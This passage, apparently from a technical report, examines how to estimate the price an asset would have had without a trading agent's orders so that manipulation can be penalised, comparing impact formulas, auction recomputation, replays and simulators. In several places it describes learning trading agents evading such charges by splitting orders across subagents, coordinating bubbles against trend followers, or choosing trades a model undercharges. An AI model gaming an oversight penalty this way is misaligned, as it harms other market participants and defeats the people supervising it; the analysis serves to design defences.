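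The agent's operator should not be able to choose the reference afterwards. Chen has the contract set a "safe default" for each type of action in advance, so that the operator cannot pick whichever default gives the lowest toll. For a trade, Chen's default is a paper trade, which the system records but never sends to the market, so it amounts to removing the order.

### One agent or all of the firm's

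With the example market's linear impact, it makes no difference to the total whether a firm removes its agents one at a time or together. Two agents that buy 2,500 shares each raise the price by $5 each and by $10 together. That changes if impact is not linear. Suppose it grows with the square root of volume, scaled so that 5,000 shares still move the price by $10:

price impact = $10 × √(shares bought / 5,000).

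Either agent alone would now raise the price by $7.07. Removing one agent's orders from the joint purchase lowers the price from $110 to $107.07, a gap of $2.93. The two agents' gaps add up to $5.86, about 59% of the joint move, and neither agent is charged for the rest. With ten agents buying 500 shares each, the gaps add up to 51% of the joint move, and this percentage approaches 50% as the number of agents grows. A firm could therefore reduce its total charge by dividing the same orders among several agents.

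The agents' gaps can also add up to more than their joint move. With linear impact, this can happen when another trader has left a stop order, here a standing instruction to buy 2,000 shares if the price reaches $108. The two agents together raise the price to $110, which triggers the stop order, and that purchase raises the price to $114. Removing either agent leaves the price at $105, too low to trigger the stop order. Each agent's gap is therefore $9, so the two gaps total $18 for a joint move of $14.

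The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to make the parts add up. It averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. In the square-root example, the agent that joins first contributes $7.07 and the second contributes $2.93, so each is responsible for the average, $5. Chen mentions Shapley-style divisions as an acceptable alternative to the toll. They require a counterfactual price for every combination of agents, or 1,024 prices for ten agents.

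A firm can get the correct total with less work by removing all its agents at once and then dividing the $10 between them. The removal should include any program to which an agent can pass orders. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes a similar point about subagents, programs that act on another agent's behalf. If the penalty depends on the state of the world and not on which agent acted, an agent cannot avoid it by using a subagent.

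### Whether other traders respond

Some investors, known to economists as trend followers, momentum traders or positive-feedback investors, buy because a price has been rising. Suppose that in the example market they buy 400 shares for each dollar by which the price has just risen. The agent buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price by $2. The followers then buy 800 shares, which adds $1.60, and that rise leads them to buy 640 more, which adds $1.28. The successive rises add up to $10. The agent caused $2 directly, and the followers' 4,000 shares account for the other $8.

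If the designer removes the agent's order but holds the followers' orders fixed, the benchmark is $108 and the gap is $2. If the followers may respond, they see no rise and buy nothing, so the benchmark is $100 and the gap is $10. An agent with 10,000 contracts gains $100,000 from the rise and loses $2,000 on its shares. With a penalty of $10,000 per dollar of gap, its reward is $78,000 under the first method and -$2,000 under the second.

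Holding other traders' orders fixed exempts some of the clearest manipulation. Spoofing works entirely through the responses of others, so removing a spoofer's cancelled orders while keeping everyone else's orders the same leaves trade prices unchanged. One argument for holding them fixed is that other traders make their own decisions, and the agent should not be charged for those decisions. This argument has some force for an informed trader, whose purchase may lead others to correct the price further and whose charge would grow with their response.

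Letting other traders respond requires a model of their behavior, such as a market simulator, and a decision about how far the response should go. Followers react within minutes, but a rival firm may redesign its strategy over months because it knows the agent is there. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing can still influence its surroundings by being present, so "the agent sent no orders" and "nobody ever deployed the agent" are different baselines. The first baseline is more practical for a charge on one day's closing price.

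Responses can also make the counterfactual unstable. Lindner and colleagues explain that in an environment sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a very different outcome, so a penalty based on a single comparison discourages all action. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. Suppose an order of 50 shares raises the simulated close by $1.10 in half of the runs and lowers it by $0.90 in the other half. The average absolute gap is $1, but the average effect is $0.10, so averaging the prices before taking the gap avoids most of the spurious penalty.

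Research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji combines the problems of joint action and response. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with positive-feedback investors, arbitrageurs with limited resources, and a few informed speculators that learn by reinforcement and can plan ahead. The speculators learned to buy together, create a bubble and then unwind their positions together at the expense of the positive-feedback investors. They did the same with falling prices. They could not communicate, and coordinated through rules triggered by the price.

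Such a scheme is hard to sustain in theory. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one that deviates. The learners overcame both difficulties, and when feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that destabilised the market. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, shows a typical path in which fundamental value rises, the speculators push the price well above it, and the price then returns to the new value. A simpler learning method without planning did not produce this pattern.

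The idea that speculators can profit from trend followers predates AI trading. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* credits it to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, and derives a version for learning agents that trade against an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. Goldstein does not report how much of the simulated rise came from the trend followers' purchases, but the scheme depends on them, and in the example above they account for 80% of the price move.

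To see how this affects a benchmark, suppose the agent's 1,000 shares are split equally between two agents, and the second has learned to buy only when it sees the first buying. The price is again $110, and the designer removes the first agent.

| What happens to everyone else | Price without the first agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All other orders stay the same | $109 | $1 |
| The followers respond, the second agent does not | $105 | $5 |
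| The followers and the second agent respond | $100 | $10 |

The last row most faithfully shows what would have happened without the first agent, and it attributes the whole bubble to that agent. If the second agent belongs to the same firm, the designer can remove both and divide the $10 between them. If it belongs to a rival, the designer has to predict how an unfamiliar program would have behaved. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each one learns in a market made up partly of the others.

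## Estimating the agent-free price with a price-impact model

Traders usually estimate how their own orders changed a price with a price-impact model, a formula that converts a list of orders into a price change. To estimate the agent-free price, the designer puts the agent's orders into the formula and subtracts the result from the observed price. If the formula gives an increase of $10 for the agent's purchase of 5,000 shares and the market closes at $110, the estimated agent-free price is $100.

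The method follows from the definition of impact. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (Donier and Bouchaud, 2015) defines impact as the price with an extra order minus the price without it. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) splits each observed return (the change in price over a short interval) into the return that would have occurred without the investor and the investor's own impact. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) calls the first part the "market-without-me" and points out that it includes everyone else's trading, sensible or not, so it is not a fundamental price.

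### What the subtraction leaves

Written out, the method is

price benchmark = observed price − modelled impact,

gap = observed price − price benchmark = modelled impact.

The observed price cancels out of the gap, so the charge depends only on the agent's orders and the model's settings. Whether news sends the close to $94 or $130, the gap for a purchase of 5,000 shares is still $10.

This has an advantage. An agent that did not trade pays nothing, whatever the news, whereas with the opening price as the baseline it would have paid $60,000 for a fall it had no part in. But the charge has become a tariff on orders, and nothing that happens in the market can correct it. The same algebra gives

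benchmark error = real impact − modelled impact,

so any effect that the model omits goes into the benchmark, as though it would have happened anyway.

In the stop-order example from the previous section, buying 5,000 shares had a real impact of $14 because the purchase triggered another trader's order. A model that covers only the agent's own purchases estimates an impact of $10. The benchmark is then $104, and the agent's reward does not correct for the other $4.

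Many impact models use only trades, so they miss conduct that works through orders alone. Such a model would give a gap of zero for a spoofer's cancelled orders and for any DRW bid that nobody accepted, although DRW's bids raised the settlement price. *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact* (2026) includes resting limit orders in its model and estimates, for six Nasdaq stocks, how quickly the orders' impact weakens with distance from the midpoint. Adding this term lets a designer penalize some of the missed conduct, but it also adds parameters to estimate.

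### The formulas in use

The simplest formula is linear permanent impact:

modelled impact = k × Q,

where Q is the number of shares bought net of sales and k is the price change per share, $0.002 in the example market. Donier and Bouchaud derive it from supply and demand. If somebody wants Q extra shares, the price has to rise until sellers offer Q more shares than the other buyers want. For a small rise, both groups respond roughly in proportion, so twice the purchase needs twice the rise. In Kyle's 1985 model, a standard account of trading between an informed trader and a market maker, k is proportional to the asset's volatility and inversely proportional to the volume that the whole market trades.

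In the example market, the impact fades and the price returns to $100 the next day. The formula would still subtract $10, estimate the agent-free price at $90, and penalize the agent again at every later close until it sold the shares.

*A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility* (2026) mentions a theoretical reason to keep permanent impact linear, which is that other shapes let traders profit from impact alone. Suppose each trade's permanent impact grew with the square root of its size, and a trade of 5,000 shares moved the price by $10. Ten purchases of 500 shares would raise the price by $3.16 each, or $31.62 in all, but a single sale of 5,000 would lower it by only $10. A trader could profit by buying in small pieces and then selling everything at once near the top of the rise.

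Transient impact lets each trade's effect fade:

modelled impact at time t = sum over earlier trades of q(s) × G(t − s).

Here q(s) is the number of shares bought at time s, and the decay kernel G gives the impact per share that remains after a given delay. Suppose G starts at $0.002 and halves every hour. An agent that buys 2,500 shares two hours before the close and 2,500 in the closing auction has a modelled impact of $1.25 + $5 = $6.25. Fitted kernels usually fall as a power of the delay, quickly at first and then very slowly.

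The formula with the most evidence behind it is the square-root law:

modelled impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Q is now the size of a whole metaorder, V is the daily volume, and σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change). Y is a coefficient that Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, put between 0.5 and 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The law also holds within a metaorder, so the price has made 71% of its move when the trader has executed half the order.

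If the designer scales each formula to give $10 for the example purchase of 5,000 shares at the close, the formulas still give different results for other purchases.

| Purchase | Linear permanent | Transient, halving hourly | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shares in the closing auction | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 2,500 two hours earlier, 2,500 in the auction | $10 | $6.25 | $10 |
| 2,500 shares in the auction | $5 | $5 | $7.07 |

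The second row shows that, surprisingly, the time taken to trade hardly matters under the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two metaorders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of market volume while it trades and the other 1%. The law gives both the same impact. A fixed decay kernel that reproduces the square-root shape would make the faster order's impact about 3.2 times as large. Bouchaud and colleagues say nobody could miss a difference that large, and the data do not show it. A designer who used such a kernel would charge an agent that trades slowly less than a third as much as one that trades quickly for the same price move.

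Under the square-root law, early shares move the price more than later ones, so the estimated impact depends on which trades are grouped into one metaorder. If the purchases in the second row count as two metaorders, their impacts add up to $14.14 before any decay. An institution decides how much to buy and then splits the order, but a learning agent may choose each order as it goes, so the designer has to invent a grouping rule. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, group consecutive market orders that the same trader places in the same direction during one session.

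Nor does the law describe what happens after the last trade. For that, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud use the formula

share of impact remaining = z^(1−β) − (z − 1)^(1−β),

where z is the time since the metaorder began divided by the time it took. With their fitted value of β, about 0.2, a one-day metaorder keeps 74% of its impact one day after it ends and 51% after nine days. Earlier research put the lasting part at two-thirds. Measurements over several days suggest that the impact goes on fading, possibly to zero.

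### How many orders a reliable estimate needs

Price impact is much harder to see in a real market than in the example market. For a share with daily volatility of 2% and an order for 1% of a day's volume, the square-root law with Y equal to 1 gives an impact of 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points, which is 20 cents on a $100 share. Over the same day, the price typically moves 200 basis points for other reasons.

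A single order therefore provides almost no information about the impact. Averaging over n independent orders reduces the noise to 200/√n basis points. With 400 orders, the standard error is 10 basis points, so an impact of 20 basis points is just detectable at two standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 2 basis points, or 10% of the impact, takes 10,000 orders. At one order per trading day, 400 orders take about 19 months and 10,000 take about 40 years.

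Fewer orders are needed if each one is executed faster. If the agent finishes in a quarter of a day, the noise falls to 100 basis points while the square-root law predicts the same impact, so 100 and 2,500 orders are enough. Pooling assets also helps, but the result then describes an average asset. *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) used a proprietary set of metaorders and still had too few to estimate a reliable kernel for each product. The orders also have to be independent. Twenty agents that buy the same share on the same afternoon are all exposed to the same news, so together they supply little more than one observation.

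Decay is harder to measure because the noise grows while the effect shrinks. By the formula above, about 10 of the original 20 basis points remain nine days after a one-day order, while ten days of ordinary price changes add up to about 630 basis points. Distinguishing the remaining impact from zero would take roughly 15,000 orders.

Since the observed price cancels, none of this noise appears in any single charge. It ends up in the coefficient, where it does not average out: if the coefficient is 10% too low, so is every charge. The damage can be calculated for the trader with 10,000 contracts. Let the modelled impact be a fraction c of the real impact, and let the weight λ equal the number of contracts. The reward for buying q shares is then

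reward = 0.002q × [10,000 × (1 − c) − q],

with a maximum of $50,000 × (1 − c)².

| Modelled impact | Most profitable purchase | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 shares | $0 |
| 10% too low | 500 shares | $500 |
| 50% too low | 2,500 shares | $12,500 |
| No charge at all | 5,000 shares | $50,000 |

A noisy estimate of the price impact can still remove most of the manipulator's profit. An estimate within 10% of the true impact would remove at least 99% of the profit. With only 400 orders, the standard error is half the impact, but an estimate one standard error too low would still remove three quarters. An estimate that is too high also stops the manipulator, but it overcharges honest buyers.

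Those figures assume that the formula has the right shape. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) calculates what portfolio managers lose by trading on a wrong impact model. Underestimating how quickly impact fades, or how strongly it flattens for large orders, reduces profits, but overestimating either can turn profits into losses because the manager underestimates the cost of trading and trades too much. The same overestimates tend to make a charge too low, because the model assumes fading or flattening that has not happened.

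### Fitting the model to public data

A firm with too few orders of its own might fit a model to public trade records. Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* They used Nasdaq data on Microsoft and Amazon shares for the 22 trading days of June 2021. Their linear model has one equation that predicts price changes from trades and another that predicts each trade from the previous 2,000 or 4,000. They then added an imaginary metaorder of 1,000 equal purchases and computed the average price path.

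During real metaorders, the price rises steeply at first and then more slowly, and it falls sharply when the buying stops. The fitted model predicted an almost straight rise and no noticeable fall. For Amazon, with the longer memory, the predicted price kept rising for a while after the last purchase. A neural network fitted to the Microsoft data gave a similar path for a metaorder of 50 trades, so the first model's linearity did not cause the mismatch.

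Naviglio and colleagues trace the problem to the equation for trades. Purchases tend to follow purchases, and the model treats the later ones as responses to the earlier ones. In the fitted equation, the coefficients on past trades added up to nearly 1. If they added up to 0.95, each share bought would eventually lead to the purchase of another 19, and the impact of those purchases would keep the price up. But according to a 2005 theory by Lillo, Mike and Farmer, purchases follow purchases mainly because institutions split large orders. An institution halfway through a large order will keep buying whether or not someone else starts.

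Some direct evidence supports this. In London data that identify the exchange member behind each trade, trade direction is much more persistent within one member's trades than between different members' trades. Trades by the investment firm Capital Fund Management (CFM) are also much more weakly connected to the market's other trades than trades in general are to one another.

When Naviglio and colleagues switched off the response of other traders, the price path became mildly curved and partly reversed, as it should. The peak impact also fell by about half. For the same data and purchases, a charge computed with the response on would therefore be about twice as large as one computed with it off. Their remedy is a parameter α, the fraction of the metaorder that triggers other trades, which they can set between 0 and 1. The previous section posed the same choice in its two extreme forms, with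 a benchmark of $108 if the trend followers did not respond and $100 if they did. The right value of α is hard to estimate from anonymous data, because a trader who copies the agent leaves much the same record as an institution that was going to buy anyway.

Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud get more realistic paths from public data without modelling other traders. They assign each trade at random to one of a few invented traders, keep the trades in their real order, and treat each invented trader's runs of purchases or sales as metaorders. On EuroStoxx futures from 2016 to 2018, about 3 million of these synthetic metaorders followed the square-root law over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. Synthetic metaorders in a French bank's shares also reproduced the curved rise and the slow decay. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) supports the method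 with a simulated market whose real metaorders are known, provided that the rule for assigning trades is suitable. For the EuroStoxx futures, the researchers had to tune the number of invented traders to get a coefficient of about 0.5. A designer would need real metaorders, or confidence in the usual coefficient, to know when to stop tuning.

*Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* (Fujiwara, Sato and Kanazawa, November 2026) casts doubt on the fitted decay kernels. It proves that, under broad conditions, the usual method finds fading impact whether or not the real impact fades. Purchases follow purchases for a long time, yet price changes are close to unpredictable. A model that adds up a fixed effect for each trade can fit both facts only if every effect fades at the rate that offsets the persistence of trading. That persistence alone therefore determines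 how fast the fitted kernel falls. If the correlation between the directions of two trades falls with the delay τ between them as 1/τ^γ, the fitted kernel falls as 1/τ^((1−γ)/2), or more slowly by a logarithmic factor in a borderline case. With γ at 0.5, a typical value, the kernel's exponent is 0.25.

To demonstrate this, Fujiwara and colleagues simulated a market in which every metaorder had a permanent square-root impact. The fitted kernel still decayed towards zero, and more data would not have corrected the error. A version of the method designed for nonlinear impact gave the same false decay. The theorem concerns the long-run decay and does not affect the square-root law, since researchers measure that law directly.

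Fujiwara and colleagues add that the kernel remains the best linear predictor of price changes from past trades, but that using it to predict one's own counterfactual impact requires further assumptions. A benchmark uses the kernel in this second way. Suppose an agent's purchase permanently raises a price from $100 to $110, but the kernel predicts that only $4 of the impact remains by the end of the week. The benchmark will then be $106, and the charge will omit $6 of the agent's $10 effect.

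### A fitted model against a learning agent

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the two ways of using limited data in the simulated market from the first section. One trader knew the correct formula for impact and estimated its parameters from a sample of metaorders. The other, the reinforcement-learning agent, had no formula. Both then looked for a profitable pattern of buying and selling.

At each of 21 steps, a trade of v shares moved the price permanently by θ × v^δ, plus noise. The exponent δ was 0.1, so large trades moved the price only a little more than small ones. To estimate δ, the researchers simulated metaorders of 1 to 20 shares, each split evenly over the 21 steps. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were as follows.

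| Volatility | From 500 metaorders | From 5,000 metaorders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.99 (1.88) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| 0.0030 | 0.79 (0.94) | 0.48 (0.22) |
| 0.0020 | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.15 (0.10) |

At the highest volatility, which is based on Microsoft's share price, 500 metaorders gave an estimate of 0.99 with a standard error larger than the permitted range of 0 to 1, so the estimate is almost uninformative. This volatility may be too high, however. The figure of 0.0168 is the volatility over an entire average metaorder, but the printed equations apply it at every step, which makes the total noise about 4.6 times as large. The middle level, 0.0030, may therefore be closer to real conditions.

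At that middle level, the learning agent's profit after 500 practice episodes averaged 0.0005. An optimiser that used parameters fitted to 500 metaorders lost 0.2562 on average over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. Only 34 of the repetitions gave a result significantly different from zero, so a minority of very bad fits probably caused most of the loss. With 5,000 metaorders, the optimiser earned 0.0001 on average, and 5 of the 100 repetitions gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce. At the lowest volatility, the optimiser with 5,000 metaorders earned 0.0013, more than the agent's 0.0005.

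The fitted model may have done so badly because the metaorders in the sample traded less than one share per step, while the optimiser could trade up to 15. Exponents of 0.1 and 0.79 are hard to tell apart at the speeds in the sample, but at 15 shares, an exponent of 0.1 makes the impact 1.3 times that of a single share, and an exponent of 0.79 makes it 8.5 times. A designer who fits a model to ordinary orders and then uses it to penalise an unusually large purchase is extrapolating in the same way.

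The loss of 0.2562 makes the comparison look worse for a charge than it is. That loss arises when an optimiser searches for the trades that look best under wrong parameters. A charge would only apply the wrong parameters to trades the agent had already chosen, though a learning agent may come to choose trades that the model undercharges. The agent's own achievement was also modest, and part of it may be due to the way its reward credited purchases. However, the fitted model had the correct formula, which no designer of a real benchmark will have.

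### Whether trades cause price moves or anticipate them

The model assumes that the agent's trade causes the price move. Suppose instead that good news is about to make the shares worth $110, and that they would close there even if the agent did nothing. The agent forecasts the news and buys 5,000 shares beforehand, and the shares close at $110. The model still subtracts $10 for the agent's impact, which puts the benchmark at $100 and penalizes the agent $100,000 for a correct forecast.

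Informed trading also distorts the coefficient. If an agent correctly forecasts that the price will rise by 20 basis points, and its own buying adds another 20, a regression of price changes on orders gives an impact of 40. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, call such regressions biased for this reason. Price changes also affect orders, since many traders wait for a price movement before they buy or sell. *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances* (2025) cites earlier work in which ignoring this effect biased the estimates of impact.

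Economists since Kyle have mostly explained impact by information, arguing that prices rise after purchases because some buyers know something. Many physicists who study markets think impact is mainly mechanical, a result of how orders use up the available supply. Maitrier and colleagues tested this with Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018, which identify the trader behind every order. They measured the impact of real metaorders in the exchange's most liquid stocks. Then they shuffled the traders' identities among the trades, built new metaorders from the shuffled data, and found the same square-root curve. Even single market orders followed a square-root law after the market had time to absorb them. The researchers conclude that impact is essentially mechanical, since shuffling destroys at least part of any information linking a metaorder's trades.

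The shuffling shows that the law does not depend on which trader sent which order. It is weaker evidence about what would happen without a particular trader. Orders on the exchange are anonymous, so market makers have to respond alike to informed and uninformed ones, even if they respond only because they fear informed traders. A shuffled metaorder also combines different people's trades, so no single person could have withheld it. Its curve describes how prices move alongside a run of purchases, but a designer needs to know where the price would have gone without the run. Maitrier and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment that used random orders, which would be better evidence, but it is unpublished.

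In 2026, Bonart proposed an explanation for why the law is a square root. Bonart starts from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable, and assumes they would remain so without any given investor. If an investor's trading creates a predictable pattern, other traders exploit it until it disappears. The investor's impact must then accumulate like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. This applies to investors whose trades are unrelated to where the price was going. For investors with strong information, Bonart derives an impact proportional to the rate of trading.

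If Bonart is right, no single kernel can work for every trader, because the market adapts to each trader's habits. A model fitted to pension funds' orders could be wrong for a trading agent, and an informed agent would need a different formula from an uninformed one. His argument also requires the strategy to stay stable long enough for others to adapt to it, which is not the case for an agent still in training.

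Bouchaud and colleagues at CFM reply that the square-root law describes the average price move, and a random walk's typical size does not determine its average direction. Deriving the law from the typical size would require the market to recognise when a metaorder begins or who is behind it, which they consider implausible when trades are anonymous. On one reading of Bonart's argument, a metaorder that starts long after the trader's previous one should not follow the law. This does not seem to match the data Bouchaud and colleagues know of, although they say they need to check again. They favour a mechanical explanation in which volumes have to balance, and cite the finding from the Tokyo records that trading speed makes no difference.

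If price impact were mechanical, the subtraction method could use the same formula for a manipulator, a pension fund and an informed trader, at least until the close. But a formula that is accurate on average across all traders may be wrong for one agent, and checking it for that agent requires the price without its orders, which nobody observed. Thumm and Chen faced this problem with a neural network they trained on synthetic markets with hidden information. In a simulator, where they could replay the same market with and without the order, the network predicted an impact of 0.38 standard deviations and the replay gave 0.28. On real cryptocurrency and share data, the predictions looked plausible, but Thumm and Chen had no replay to compare them with.

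## Estimating it by re-running the market, from comparable assets or by experiment

Thumm and Chen could not check their network on real shares because they had no way to replay a real market without one trader's orders. Such a replay is possible in a call auction. In other markets, a designer can simulate the traders' reactions, predict the price from assets the agent did not trade, or withhold some of the agent's orders at random and compare the results.

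### Recomputing an auction

In a call auction, the exchange collects orders for several minutes without executing any. It then finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands and executes every trade at that price. Because a fixed rule sets the price from the list of orders, a designer can delete the agent's orders and apply the rule again.

Suppose the other traders in the example market have sent the orders below to the closing auction, and the trader with 10,000 contracts adds an order to buy 5,000 shares at any price.

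| Price | Others would buy | Others would sell | Total demand with the manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| $104 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| $108 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| $110 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| $112 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |

The price at which the most shares trade is $110 with the manipulator's order and $100 without it. The designer can calculate this $10 gap without estimating a coefficient or choosing a formula for price impact.

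The recomputation is exact only if the other orders would have been the same without the manipulator's. Exchanges usually publish an indicative price while they collect orders, and traders react to it. Suppose another trader sees the indicative price jump and sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at any price. The auction now closes at $108. Deleting the manipulator's order but keeping this sale gives a benchmark of $98, although the seller would have stayed away and the price would have been $100. The computed gap is therefore $10 instead of the real $8. If the seller had set a minimum price of $105, the recomputation would have been correct, because the order would not have traded at $100. A limit order like this already specifies what its sender would do at other prices.

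A recent Indian case provides real figures. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, introduced closing auctions on 3 August 2026. Ten days later, when options on the Sensex share index expired, SEBI noticed sudden jumps in the indicative index. In its interim order, reproduced in Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026), SEBI accuses two firms of separately manipulating the auction in opposite directions. It issued the order without hearing either firm.

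Copthall, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, held options that gained from a higher close. It sent three bursts of buy orders across the 30 shares in the index, priced about 3% above the reference price, the highest price allowed. The effect of the bursts relative to their size varied widely.

| Copthall's orders | Value | Rise in the indicative index | Points per ₹1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:20:42 | ₹666 million | 362 | 544 |
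| 15:24:08 to 15:24:20 | ₹1,266 million | 133 | 105 |
| 15:26:14, cancelled seven seconds later | ₹981 million | 66 | 67 |

Other traders' orders arrived in the same seconds, so Copthall's orders were not the only cause of the rises. Even so, an eightfold difference in the effect per rupee would be hard to capture with a formula that depends only on order size. A recomputation would account for the difference because it uses the orders that were waiting at each moment.

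It would have more trouble with Copthall's share of the auction, which was 86.6% of the value bought in the index's shares. Without Copthall's orders, the closing price would have depended on the few remaining buyers and on bids that had gone unfilled at lower prices. Other investors might have bid more if they had seen a lower indicative price, and some sellers might not have taken part.

The other firm, the broker Mansi, held put options, which gain when the index falls. It placed sell orders worth about ₹1.4 billion in eight shares, many priced well below the reference price, and cancelled them between 15:26:02 and 15:26:05. The indicative index rose by 233 points. SEBI infers that the orders had been holding the index down by at least that much. This is close to an actual re-run of the auction, because the other orders were the same just before and just after the cancellation. However,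 the figure depends on Copthall's high bids being in the auction, and SEBI attributes the jump to the combination of those bids and the cancellation of the sell orders.

Recomputing only the final auction would have missed almost all of Mansi's conduct, because nearly all its orders were gone by then and deleting them would hardly change the close. Its alleged profit came from selling its put options while the indicative index was low. A charge would therefore have to recompute the indicative price each time the agent trades something tied to it.

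American electricity markets routinely use a similar recomputation. Power plants submit offers, and software finds the cheapest combination that meets demand. New York's grid operator applies a "conduct and impact" test. It compares each offer with a reference level, usually based on the plant's past accepted offers or its estimated costs. Outside the most congested areas, an offer fails the conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by 300% or by $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. The operator then solves the market again with reference levels in place of the failed offers. If the original offers raised the price by more than 200% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower, the operator applies the reference levels.

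Replacing a large power plant's offer with a normal one avoids the shortage that deleting the plant might cause. The arithmetic is again exact, but when that plant sets the price, any error in the reference level carries over directly into the price. The wide thresholds allow for such errors but also let small manipulations through. A trading agent has no fuel costs from which to estimate a normal bid, so its designer would need another standard, such as the pension fund's even schedule.

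### Replaying a continuous market

Most shares trade in a continuous market, where an order can trade as soon as it arrives. In such a market, deleting the agent's orders from the day's record and matching the rest again gives a poor estimate of what the price would have been without the agent. Suppose the agent buys 5,000 shares during the afternoon and the price climbs to $110. By the close, other traders have responded by moving their bids to $109.98 and their offers to $110.02. Those quotes are still in the record, so the replay also ends near $110, and the gap between the actual and replayed prices is close to zero.

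Removing the agent's orders from the replay also changes which other orders trade. A seller who traded with the agent now has no buyer, so the sell order stays in the book and may trade with someone who in reality bought from someone else. After a few such changes, the replayed market differs from the one the recorded traders were responding to.

Researchers who train trading agents on historical data face the same difficulty when they add orders to the record. Hafsi and Vittori (2024) note in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* that this approach generally captures only temporary impact, because the price must return to its recorded path. Ragel and Challet point out in *Data Time Travel and Consistent Market Making* that inserting an order while leaving later orders unchanged assumes that its impact is zero. They call the resulting biases "certainly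 important but hard to quantify".

Their remedy is to jump to a different point in the record when the agent acts. The program looks for another moment when the market was in a similar state and someone took that action. Training continues from there, so the agent sees how traders responded to a real order. A market-making agent earned significantly more with this method than with an ordinary replay, which suggests that ordinary replays can distort training considerably.

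A designer could reverse the method by looking for moments that resembled the one before the agent's purchase but where nobody made such a purchase. The average price path from those moments would be the benchmark. It is hard to decide what counts as similar. Ragel and Challet match moments on the size of the bid-ask spread, whether buyers or sellers have more shares waiting at the best prices, and the type of action. Two moments can match on all three and still differ in the day's news. Ragel and Challet also emphasise that order books respond to events long past, so the method looks better suited to one small order than to an afternoon of buying.

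### Simulating the other traders

A simulator replaces the recorded traders with programs that can respond to the agent's orders. To estimate the agent's effect, the designer starts the simulated market from the day's conditions, runs it once with the agent's orders and once without, and averages the difference in the closing price over many pairs of runs. If each simulated close has a standard deviation of $2 for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the two runs of each pair are independent, 400 pairs give a standard error of about 14 cents. Using the same random numbers for both runs of a pair can reduce this error.

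A simulator can produce repeated runs much faster than the real market, where 400 orders might take 19 months to collect. But extra runs reduce only the sampling error. If the simulated traders respond too weakly to the agent's orders, the average will settle on an effect that is too small.

Agent-based simulators specify the traders directly. Hafsi and Vittori use one called ABIDES, with 1,000 traders that act at random, 102 that trade on an estimate of fundamental value, 12 that follow recent trends, and market makers that update their quotes every second. Price impact arises from these traders' reactions rather than from a built-in formula. The designer's assumptions still determine the impact, because adding value traders tends to make the price return sooner and adding trend followers tends to prolong the rise.

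Simulators based on a Hawkes process model the flow of orders as a whole. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily makes further events more likely, so a purchase can trigger a burst of purchases, cancellations and new offers. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) measures how well such a simulator reproduces price impact. The test agent bought 1,200 shares over 1,200 seconds, after the market had run without it for 100 seconds. The price rose with the square root of the quantity bought and then partly fell back.

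They fitted the fall with the formula for remaining impact from the previous section and got a β of 0.168. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud had found 0.19 using real trades. In the simulated market, 78% of the peak impact remains after one further period as long as the purchase, compared with 75% if β is 0.19. After nine periods, the figures are 57% and 53%. If the value from real trades is correct, the simulator would be wrong by about 40 cents after nine periods for a purchase that moved the price by $10.

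That is a good match for the shape of the price path, but the size of the effect is less certain. In a separate test in which the agent's trading equalled about 4.5% of the other traders' volume, its average cost relative to the starting price was 7.05 for purchases and 10.36 for sales. Either the simulated market responds differently to purchases and sales, or the averages are still noisy. Either way, a benchmark computed from the simulator would have the same discrepancy.

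Generative simulators use a neural network trained on recorded order messages to predict the next message, much as a language model predicts the next word. They can reproduce details of the order book that their designers did not specify. But they learn from the same anonymous records as the models in the previous section, where purchases follow purchases largely because institutions split their orders. A network trained on these records may respond to the agent's purchases with more purchases, as if the first had caused the others. Naviglio and colleagues found that their neural network produced much the same unrealistic price path as their linear model.

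None of these simulators includes the day's news unless the designer supplies it, and without the news, a simulated close of $100 is weak evidence of where the real market would have closed. The designer can instead subtract the difference between the paired runs from the observed price. The simulator then serves as an elaborate impact model. It can include stop orders and trend followers, which a formula would leave out, but the observed price still cancels from the gap.

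### Predicting the price from comparable assets

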